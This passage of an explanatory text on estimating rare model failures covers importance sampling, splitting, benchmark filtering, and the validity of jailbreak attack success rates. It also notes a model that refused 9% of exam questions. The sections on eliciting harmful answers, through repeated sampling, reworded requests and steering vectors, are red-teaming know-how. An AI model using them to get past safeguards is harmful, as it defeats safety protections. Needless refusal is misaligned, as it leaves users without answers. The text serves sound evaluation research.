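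Computing the weights of an attack's output instead would be difficult. A gradient attack without random restarts always turns the same seed into the same image, so its $V$ puts all the probability on that image and none on any other failure, which breaks the support condition. Random seeds or restarts spread the output over more images, but to compute $V(x)$ for an image, the tester would have to find every starting point from which the attack ends at that image. For an evolutionary attack, they would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of mutations and selections that leads there. They would also need $P(x)$, which nobody has written out for images.

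So an optimiser produces failures without usable weights, but it can still help the tester choose $V$. If an attack suggests that the reader has trouble with thin strokes, the tester can draw extra thin digits from the mail, using sampling probabilities they set themselves.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

*Multilevel splitting* searches for failures while estimating their probability. Webb and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). As Dong, Huang and colleagues explain in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), the motivation is that an engineer needs to know what proportion of the inputs near an image produce errors, and whether that proportion is acceptably low, not just whether any error exists.

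The method needs a score $s$ that rises as an input gets closer to failure. For a classifier this could be the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which reaches zero when the model makes a mistake. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the probability of reaching the final level $L_K$ as a product of larger probabilities:

$$P(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s\ge L_k \mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big),\qquad L_0=-\infty .$$

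For noise around one scanned digit, it could go like this:

1. Draw 1,000 noisy copies of the digit and compute their scores.
2. Set the first level so that the top 10% pass it. Discard the rest, and duplicate the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Move each duplicate by small random steps that preserve the original noise distribution, and reject any step that takes it below the level.
4. Set the next level from the new scores and repeat until the level reaches zero.

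If 30% of the copies are past zero after five such levels, the estimate is $0.1^5 \times 0.3$, or three in a million. Plain sampling would need about 33 million draws to produce 100 failures at that rate, while splitting needs six groups of 1,000, plus the steps in between.

Splitting works well only if the score tracks how close a copy is to failing. If the score stays flat until just before a failure, the survivors are no closer to failing than the copies the tester discarded. The survivors can also all descend from a few copies and end up in the same failure region, missing the others. The three in a million is the failure rate for one digit under the noise that the tester chose to add, not the failure rate for the mail.

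### Labelling the doubtful inputs first

Suppose the post office has many scans from its own mail but can pay to label only a few. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) points out that, for very accurate networks, a plain random sample wastes most of the labels on inputs the network gets right.

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) describes DeepEST, a method that oversamples inputs the model is likely to get wrong, judged by signals such as low confidence or high surprise, and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. The correction is easy because the tester sets the probability of picking each input.

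For example, suppose the reader has low confidence in 2,000 of 100,000 scans. The tester labels 500 of those, or a quarter, and finds 200 errors. They also label 490 of the other 98,000, or one in 200, and find two errors. Each error in the first group counts as four and each in the second as 200, so the estimate is $(200\times4 + 2\times200)/100{,}000$, or 1.2%. The tester has found 202 errors with 990 labels, where a plain random sample of that size would have contained about 12, but the two errors from the second group account for a third of the estimate.

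*DeepSample* (2024) introduces five more sampling methods of this kind and compares them with three existing ones. According to the summary in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026), sampling separately within groups, or with unequal probabilities, tended to give good estimates of accuracy. Methods that prioritise uncertain predictions, or adapt to earlier results, were better at finding failures early.

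Asgari and colleagues tested whether findings like these, nearly all from image models, hold for language models that classify code, for instance as vulnerable or safe. Across 17 fine-tuned models and 13 ways of selecting tests, only some of the findings held. A model's uncertainty was still a good guide to failures, but signals from its internal representations gave more reliable accuracy estimates, and the results varied a lot between tasks and models. They found no systematic trade-off between estimating accuracy and finding failures when they used statistical sampling.

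### Adding up cells by how often they occur

Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into cells small enough that inputs with different correct labels should not share one. For each cell, they estimate the probability that an input in use falls there and the failure rate within the cell, neither of which DeepHyperion's map of digits gave. They multiply the two for each cell and add up the products to get the overall failure rate. They estimate the probabilities by smoothing a set of unlabelled inputs into a density, and the failure rates by testing random points in each cell or using splitting.

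| Data | Test error | Average over cells | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The square is a small practice problem with two classes and 62,500 cells. Weighting raises its estimate because the errors lie near the border between the classes, where the points are also dense. On MNIST, weighting cuts the estimate by about two thirds, so the cells that failed most must have been less common.

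The weighted figures are still far from the test errors, although both should estimate the same quantity if the test data are a random sample of the inputs seen in use. For the square, one possible reason is that many cells contain no labelled point. In those cells, Zhao and colleagues treat the model's most common prediction as the correct label, so a cell that the model mostly gets wrong is counted as mostly right.

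For the images, the problem is probably the assumption that inputs are spread evenly within a small region. Neither handwriting nor photographs vary the way random pixel changes do. The 23% for CIFAR-10 may therefore be a better estimate for slightly noisy photographs than for ordinary ones.

Images also have far too many cells to visit. Zhao and colleagues compressed each digit to 8 numbers and each photograph to 16, and looked only at the 170,000 most common cells for digits and the 23,000 most common for photographs. As a precaution, they suggest counting every unvisited cell as a complete failure, which works only if the visited cells hold nearly all the probability.

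### Two kinds of chance in a language model

A classifier gives the same image the same label every time. A language model usually picks each next *token* (a word or part of one) at random, so one prompt can get a refusal on the first attempt and harmful help on the thousandth. Write $q(x)$ for the probability that the response to prompt $x$ is a failure. The overall rate is

$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,q(x).$$

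$P$ describes which prompts people send, and $q$ describes what the model does with each. Knowing $q$ to nine decimal places for one prompt tells a tester almost nothing about $p$. But a tester who tries a thousand prompts once each will see no failure on most of the prompts where $q$ is below a few percent.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a single attempt per request can miss many failures. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak wording, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

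Importance sampling suits this problem much better than it suits images, because a language model gives the exact probability of any text it might write. The tester draws $k$ responses $y_i$ from a second model $r$ that fails more often, and reweights them with the probabilities from the model under test, $m$:

$$\hat q(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{m(y_i\mid x)}{r(y_i\mid x)}\,\mathbf 1[y_i\text{ is a failure}],\qquad y_i\sim r .$$

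Angell and colleagues make the second model by adding a fixed vector to the original's internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely. They mix in some of the original model's probabilities so that the support condition still holds. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, and any mistakes the judge makes affect the estimates.

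Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further and use gradients to change the weights of the second model. The optimiser searches for a better distribution to sample from, not for a failing text, so the probabilities remain computable. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, with GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For simple events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, such as certain tokens appearing in the output, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling with the same computation. The estimates are still rough. With 128 responses per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

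### When the second model fails in the wrong way

Yang and colleagues warn that a tester cannot use the observed weights to confirm that the sample covers failures nobody has seen. Mixing a small share of the original model's probabilities into the second model's satisfies the support condition in principle, but a sample of a thousand responses may still contain none of the failures that matter.

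Reichherzer and colleagues observed this. Their method compares a model before and after safety training, then shifts the token probabilities in the opposite direction to the training, past the original model, until failures are common. They label about 1,000 responses from this altered model. They can then either reweight the failures, as above, or estimate how fast the failure rate changes as the probabilities shift and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model.

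On one coding task, direct testing found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. Reweighting gave an estimate of 1.3% of that rate, with a 95% interval whose upper limit was 2% of it. The altered model's failures included none of the failing programs that the real model wrote. The margin of error looked small because it did not account for these missing failures, as with the sample made up only of crossed sevens.

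Extrapolation was only 31% too high on that task. In 37 of 41 cases, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. On another task, however, it gave only 12% of the true rate. It also depends on the failure rate changing at a steady pace all the way back. Since the two methods fail for different reasons, a large gap between their estimates is a good reason to run more direct tests.

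Splitting also works on text. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model at intervals and sort the unfinished responses into groups. They copy responses in sparse groups that look promising, remove some from crowded groups, and adjust the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is right on average however they form the groups, but the grouping affects how much it varies from run to run.

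In one test, a small model had to continue a children's story. Direct sampling gave a reference probability of $1.24\times10^{-5}$ for a toxic continuation, based on about 13 toxic stories in a million. A version of the method that grouped stories by the model's internal representations gave an average estimate of $1.25\times10^{-5}$, but the spread between runs was $2.07\times10^{-5}$. With random groups, about nine runs in ten gave an estimate of zero, and the method was roughly a fifth as efficient as direct sampling.

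### Rates over prompts

Parulekar and Liu study how often a random prompt makes a model output a particular rare token. Their models always choose the most likely next token, so only the prompt varies. The rates range from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. To find the true values, they used results from about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution, which is feasible only because the models have one to four layers.

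Importance sampling over prompts often returned zero for the rarest tokens, because the search never found a prompt that produced them. Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the model's internal activations, which vary smoothly, unlike text. This avoids most of the zeros, but the method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and a poor fit in the tails caused some of its worst underestimates. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, so someone who has to rule out a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

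Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with both kinds of chance. They call $q(x)$ the *elicitation probability* of a prompt and try to forecast the highest one that will come up among many more prompts than they have tested. They do this in three steps:

1. Measure $q$ for each test prompt and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln q)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that near the top the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Fit that line.
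3. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one prompt in 100,000.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst prompt in 100 has $q=e^{-8}$, or 0.03%, and the worst in 1,000 has $q=e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has halved the exponent. If that pattern continues, the worst in 10,000 will have $q=e^{-2}$, about 14%, and the worst in 100,000 will have $q=e^{-1}$, about 37%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each might well show no failures.

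Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts per substance. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, which included test sets as small as 100 prompts, 72% were.

The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

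Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because that takes little compute, but harmful help can take many other forms. A smaller experiment sampled whole responses and looked for a key word. Its forecasts of whether the worst prompt's $q$ would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

The overall risk of a harmful response can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce one. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one such response is about 63%. An optimiser that searches for the worst prompt would miss this risk. Jones and colleagues add that optimisers can find failures too rare to come up in practice.

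### When the inputs change

Every estimate in this section describes the distribution the tester sampled from. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution, and study only changes in the number of prompts. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumption about their datasets but doubt that it holds in practice, since people often collect equal numbers of each class.

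Angell and colleagues also predicted risk on unseen prompts. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, then used 30% of the rewordings for evaluation and treated the other 70% as deployment prompts. The predictions were good, but both parts came from the same pool of rewordings, so this doesn't test how well the method predicts risk when people start asking for other things.

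Their estimates were also sensitive to how a request was worded. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was $1.3\times10^{-7}$ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst of 25 rewordings. The first figure is too small to check with 10,000 direct samples, and picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the contrast, but direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. If one user in a million chose the worst wording, that would add $2.8\times10^{-7}$ to the failure rate for this request, about twice as much as all the users who chose the original wording.

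A tester can work out how much such a change could matter. Let $s$ be the share of inputs in use that belong to kinds the test never sampled. After $n$ clean tests, the failure rate could be as high as

$$(1-s)\,\frac{3}{n}+s .$$

With 10,000 tests, no failures and $s=1\%$, the bound is about 1.03%, or 34 times the original bound of 0.03%. Running a million more tests of the kinds already tested would barely lower it.

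A tester can estimate $s$ from recent logs without labelling answers as right or wrong. If the tester looks through 10,000 random inputs from last week and finds none of a new kind, $s$ is probably below 0.03% too. This works only for differences that the tester can recognise, and only for last week. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the estimated distribution from live data and watching for sudden changes, and Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while the model is in use. Neither suggestion solves the problem, raised by Jones and colleagues, that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model.

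## What the gap means for benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Like any test error, its score applies only to the distribution its items came from. Two common practices make that distribution depend on the models. Some benchmark makers keep only the items that certain models get wrong. Safety testers often attack each model and rank the models by *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of attacked items, that a judge counts as failures. Both practices find real failures, but readers can easily mistake the resulting percentages for failure rates.

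### Keeping what a model gets wrong

Building a test set from the items that chosen models fail is called *adversarial filtering*. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues used it to build ImageNet-A, introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They gathered photographs of 200 ImageNet categories from the web, deleted those that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly, and picked 7,500 from the rest. The photographs are unaltered, so each is a natural input, but the collection isn't a random sample of anything people photograph. A different network, DenseNet-121, classified only about 2% of the 7,500 photographs correctly.

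People can also write new items while testing them on the model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) used this method for *Adversarial NLI*. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Writers saw at once whether the model had answered correctly, and had an incentive to make it fail. The researchers collected items in three rounds, using BERT-Large in the first and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. Before each new round, they retrained the model on the earlier rounds' data. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built Dynabench, a platform where this process can continue for as long as people keep writing items.

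A small example shows how such filtering affects scores. Models A and B each answer 1,000 items. Both always answer the same 600 easy items correctly. On each of the other 400, each model has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the other model.

| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B right | 700 | 100 |
| B wrong | 100 | 100 |

Suppose models A and B each score 80% on a 1,000-item test, and B correctly answers half of the 200 items that A gets wrong. If the benchmark maker keeps only those 200 items, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. Keeping only the items that B gets wrong would reverse the scores. The 50-point gap comes entirely from which model was used to filter the items.

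A's score on a second run of the filtered test depends on why it was right half the time. An image classifier, which repeats its answers, would score 0% again. A language model might have an even chance of being right on each try. It would then get about 100 of the 200 items right, raising its score from 0% to about 50% without any change to the model.

B's score of 50% also depends on its mistakes being independent of A's. If B comes from the same base model and agrees with A on nine in ten of the hard items, it still scores 80% on the full set, but only 10% on the items that A failed.

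Filtering for failures also raises the share of items with wrong recorded answers. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 items have a wrong recorded answer, and a model truly answers 90% of all items correctly. It fails about 97 of the other 970 items, and about 27 of the 30 are scored as failures because the model's correct answer doesn't match the recorded one. Of these 124 failures, 22% have a wrong recorded answer, compared with 3% of the original items. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the share is about 75%. As with generated images, people need to check apparent failures more carefully when the model is better.

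### What filtering does to a ranking

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with 18 language models and four datasets. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test natural language inference, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The researchers adapted an existing algorithm, AFLite, which works roughly as follows:

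1. Train the filtering model on a small part of the training data, and use it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random subsets of the training items in this form.
3. Remove every test item that more than a set share of the simple classifiers get right.
4. Remove the easiest training items too, and repeat until a round removes few items.

They ran this with each of the 18 models as the filter and then tested all 18 on the remaining examples. Stronger filters generally made the test harder for all the models. On the full MNLI set, the models scored between 60.2% and 90.8%. When the strongest model was the filter, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%.

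The models' ranking changed from filter to filter, especially on MNLI and SNLI. A model also tended to do worse when the filter came from the same base model. Apart from the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, nearly all dropped in rank under their own filter, often by several places, and none rose.

Phang and colleagues give two interpretations of the unstable rankings. Filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or the strongest filters may leave items so hard that most models are close to guessing and a few lucky answers can change the order. Either way, someone choosing a model from such a ranking is relying partly on chance. But lucky guesses cannot explain the extra penalty on the filtering model, because it went in the same direction almost every time.

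They also checked how much people agreed on the labels. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and the recorded answer was the one that at least three chose. The stronger the filter, the less people agreed on the items it left. Some of those items may be mislabelled and others hard or ambiguous. Scoring against the majority answer treats a 3–2 split as unanimous, so the researchers suggest collecting more labels and testing whether models can predict how people's answers are split.

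Adversarial NLI showed a similar penalty. On the second and third rounds, most models did no better than chance, which was about a third. RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than chance because people had written the items to exploit its mistakes. Only two of the models in this part of the study had been used to collect data, though, so the evidence is weaker than for AFLite.

In *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue more generally that test sets built this way guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities that people wanted to measure. For example, if the filtering model already handles negation well, filtering removes most items about negation. A later model could get worse at negation without losing any points.

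There is still a good case for hard test sets. Suppose one model fails on 1% of natural items and another on 0.5%. On 1,000 random items they would make about ten errors and five, a difference that could easily be luck. Now suppose all their errors fall within the same hard 2% of items. On 1,000 of those hard items, the models would score about 50% and 75%, a difference too large to put down to luck. The test maker must find the hard items without favouring either model, for instance by filtering with several unrelated models. Phang and colleagues suggest combining filters for this reason, but note that it would take much more computing and would still favour items on which people disagree.

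A filtered set can also reveal weaknesses that an ordinary test has too few examples to show. Phang's team conclude that adversarial construction is viable if the items still cover the skill the benchmark is meant to test. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging the set's difficulty by the filtering model's score.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. Phan, Gatti and colleagues explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that they built it because leading models already scored over 90% on popular tests. The questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. A $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next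 500.

Before submitting a question, the contributor had to try it on a panel of models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were tested on every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview only on those without images. All the models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Two rounds of human review then reduced these to the final set, with some questions held back as a private test.

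The other 57,000 attempts don't establish that the models answered 57,000 questions correctly, because contributors could change a question and try again, so several attempts may be versions of the same question. Retrying also makes it more likely that a question passes the screening by luck. If each of six models has an independent 30% chance of answering a question correctly, all six will fail, and the question will pass, about 12% of the time. With five slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 47%, and each model would still have a 30% chance of answering that version correctly if asked again.

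The table gives the scores on the full public set that Phan and colleagues reported.

| Model | On the screening panel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |

The researchers say the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the panel models' few correct answers to randomness in the models' output and guessing on multiple-choice questions. They also warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

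The exam leaves out expert-level questions that the panel of models could answer, however many there were, so the best score of 8.0% does not mean that AI in early 2025 could answer only 8% of expert-level questions. The score is also not a fair measure of the gap between models and experts, because every question had a contributor who was supposed to know the answer and a panel of models that mostly did not. Professors would likewise do badly on an exam built from questions that professors get wrong and models answer correctly.

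Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were not used in the screening and still scored only 3.0% and 6.6%, so the filter does not fully explain the low scores. Their mistakes may have overlapped with the panel's, but most of the questions were evidently hard for models of that period in general. On the questions without images, o3-mini, which could read only text, scored 13.4%, compared with 7.8% for o1. Part of this lead may be because o3-mini was not on the panel either.

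Scores have risen steeply since. In early 2026, *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper about another reasoning benchmark, reported a top score of about 38% on the exam's public leaderboard. Phan's team had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, the figure accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

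On 2,500 questions, the rise from 8.0% to 74.2% is about 1,650 more correct answers. The sampling margin is under two percentage points for either score, so chance cannot explain the rise. Newer models also had the advantage that the questions were not filtered against them, but this cannot explain much of the rise, because other models outside the filtering panel did badly in 2025. Models have become far better at answering difficult questions with short, checkable answers.

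It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the model alone. The 2025 scores were for models without tools. The makers had used the search-capable models of the time to try to remove questions that a web search would answer, but a newer model may search much better. The public questions have also been available since early 2025, which is one reason for keeping a private set. If a model did much worse on the private questions than on the public ones, that would suggest it had learned some of the public answers.

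Some of the remaining 25.8% may reflect errors in the answer key rather than errors by the model. After two rounds of auditing, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the recorded answer to 15.4% of the public questions. The audit sampled 200 questions, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. A disputed answer may still be right, since a reviewer may have missed an old paper that settles the question. But if all the disputed answers were wrong and the model lost points on all of them, it would have truly failed only about 10% of the questions.

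Refusals can change the result too. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes an earlier model that scored 53% on the exam in independent testing by the company Artificial Analysis, even though it refused 9% of the questions. Across the benchmarks covered, the model was at or near the top when testers let an older model answer the refused questions, but dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but it is not a wrong answer, so a report should give the share of refusals and the share of wrong answers separately.

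These scores don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. A model that gets 74% of these questions right will not fail on 26% of the questions people ask it at work, which are mostly much easier and often have no single short answer. The designers say that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research independently. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' list of its tests, now includes the original exam under "legacy evaluations", and the current index uses a refined version called HLE-Diamond.

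*Humanity's First Exam*, a newer benchmark with a deliberately similar name, filters for failures very differently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted easy tasks on which models still slip, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They tried each candidate prompt four times on each of five models and required at least one error in the 20 answers. If every answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a prompt passes this filter 18% of the time. At 5%, it passes 64% of the time.

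The two filters largely explain why the scores at release were so different. Humanity's Last Exam generally required every panel model to fail, and the best model scored 8.0% on the full set. Humanity's First Exam required just one wrong answer from any of five models, and the five top-scoring models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the prompts into families of four closely related prompts and measured how often a model was consistently right across a family. The five top-scoring models averaged 85.8% on that measure. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which gives developers a specific weakness to work on.

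The researchers drew their categories from failures people had shared on social media and chose prompts where a failure would look absurd, so the 85.8% does not measure how often these models succeed at simple tasks in general. The result is still a good reason for someone who plans to automate a simple visual task to run the same input more than once before trusting the model.

### When attack success rates are comparable

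With filtering, testers choose a fixed set of items before comparing models on it. When they measure attack success rates, they search for failures as part of the measurement, and they may search harder on one model than on another.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when such rates support claims that one model is safer, or one attack more effective, than another. They treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as a success, which harmful requests the attacker might make and how often, and what the attacker can do. They then set two conditions.

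- **Conceptual coherence:** the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. A doctor would not compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, however many patients were in the trial.
- **Measurement validity:** each reported rate must be a good estimate of its probability. The requests must be of the intended kind, and the judge must apply the intended definition of success.

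The first condition often fails because testers count attempts differently. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

If an attack has a $p = 2\%$ chance of succeeding on each try, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. Two testers using the same attack, model and requests could therefore publish success rates of 2% and 64% if one tries each request once and the other counts any success in 50 tries.

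Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this fault. It concluded that one attack, with a reported success rate of 89%, was more effective than another, with a rate of 31%. But the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. An attack with only a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The first attack may still be more effective, but we can't tell from these two rates.

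Giving every model the same number of tries makes the comparison coherent, but the ranking can still depend on the number. Take two invented models:

| Model | Success in one try | Any success in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance on each try | 2% | 64% |
| One request in ten always succeeds, the rest never do | 10% | 10% |

The upper model looks five times safer with one try and six times less safe with 50. Both results are correct, but the one-try rate matters more if the system blocks people after a failed attempt, and the 50-try rate if they can keep trying without penalty. Reporting only one rate means assuming how many tries an attacker gets.

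Chouldechova's team found something similar in an experiment on two older Llama 2 models. They sent 100 harmful requests under 49 sampling settings and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The average success rate for a single response stayed around 20% under nearly all settings. But the share of requests with at least one success rose considerably under the more random settings, because many requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

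Repetition alone can therefore look like a strong attack. The researchers sent one of these models 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, and the judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same requests had reported 88% for its best attack on that model, also with about 50 tries, and under 60% for most of its other attacks. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Anyone who claims that an attack works should show that it beats sending the unaltered request the same number of times.

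### Harmless requests and uneven judges

Even with the same number of tries, a success rate can be misleading if the requests don't test what they are meant to test. The same set of 160 requests was supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but according to Chouldechova and colleagues, it includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Between 31% and 52% of the requests counted as successes on the models in the earlier study without any attack. In the political activities category, the researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests. They considered seven borderline and two plainly allowed.

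A model that answers such questions is being helpful, but the benchmark scores it as unsafe. A stricter model that refuses them gets a better safety score, but the difference in scores does not show whether either model would help with something dangerous.

The judge is the other source of error. Write $\alpha$ for the true success probability, $t$ for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $u$ for the share of real refusals and other non-successes that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected success rate for single responses is

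$$t\,\alpha + u\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable, with $\alpha = 50\%$, and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected rates are 46% and 60%. The judge has $t = 76\%$ and $u = 16\%$ on the first model's responses, and $t = 90\%$ and $u = 30\%$ on the second's. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both models.

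Judges disagree with one another, and they also make different mistakes on different models. In one study the researchers cite, two kinds of judge often mistook one model's particular way of refusing for a harmful answer, but rarely made this error on other models. In another comparison in that study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so the two judges disagreed about which model was safer.

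If people label a sample of each model's responses, testers can estimate $t$ and $u$ and solve for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate}-u}{t-u}.$$

In the example, this gives $(0.46-0.16)/0.60$ and $(0.60-0.30)/0.60$, both 50%. The correction needs separate labels for each model, and it becomes unreliable when $t$ and $u$ are close, because a small error in either changes the answer a lot.

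If a tester tries each request several times and counts any success, a judge's false alarms raise the reported success rate with each added try. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly counts 1% of its responses as successes. With one try per request, the reported success rate is about 1%. With 50 tries, it is 39% if the judge's errors are independent. A tester who counts any success therefore needs a far more accurate judge than one who counts single responses, or has to check the apparent successes by hand.

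Attacks are still just as useful for finding failures. Chouldechova's team criticize turning a collection of harmful answers into a percentage and using it to rank models. They exclude work that uses attacks only as a kind of "existence proof" from this criticism.

### What a benchmark report should state

A reader can interpret a benchmark score correctly only if the report explains how the items and failures were found. For Humanity's Last Exam, much of this information is available:

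| What to state | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|
| Population | Academic questions with short, checkable answers, in over a hundred subjects |
| Sampling | An open call to experts, with prizes; not a random sample |
| Filtering models | Six named models, with a rule for each type of question |
| Attempts | Over 70,000 logged, of which about 13,000 passed the screening |
| Oracle error | Expert disagreement on about 15% of the public questions |
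| Scores on unfiltered items | None for a sample of the rejected questions |

The population should be specific enough for users to tell whether it includes their intended tasks. "Programming" is too broad if most of the items are in Python and the user writes in Go. Diddee and colleagues found that models near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank near the bottom on relevant items from HellaSwag, which ask for the right continuation of a text. HellaSwag was adversarially filtered, so the filter as well as the format may have affected that ranking. If the makers drew the items at random from logs of real use, they should give the dates of the logs.

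Reports should give the name, version and settings of each model used to filter items, the number of tries per item, and the exact rule for keeping an item, since "at least one model failed" and "every model failed" produce very different tests. They should also mark these models in the results table, along with any that share a base model with them. A reader can then see that a low score may be partly due to the filter.

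The number of attempts matters both in building a test and in scoring it. For attacks, a report should give the success rate for a single try, the share of requests where at least one try succeeds, and the number of tries. Publishing the result of every try would let readers calculate the rate for the number of tries they care about. For tasks that have to work every time, the share of items a model gets right on every try is more useful.

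Oracle error is the estimated share of wrong answers in the answer key or, if a judge grades the answers, the rates at which it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones for each model. A two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better when experts dispute 15% of the answers in the key, unless the models also differ on the undisputed ones.

Finally, benchmarks should report scores on natural inputs separately from scores on inputs found by searching for failures. An average of the two depends on how many of each the makers happened to include. If an attacker submits some of the inputs a model receives in use, readers can weight the two scores by their estimate of that share.

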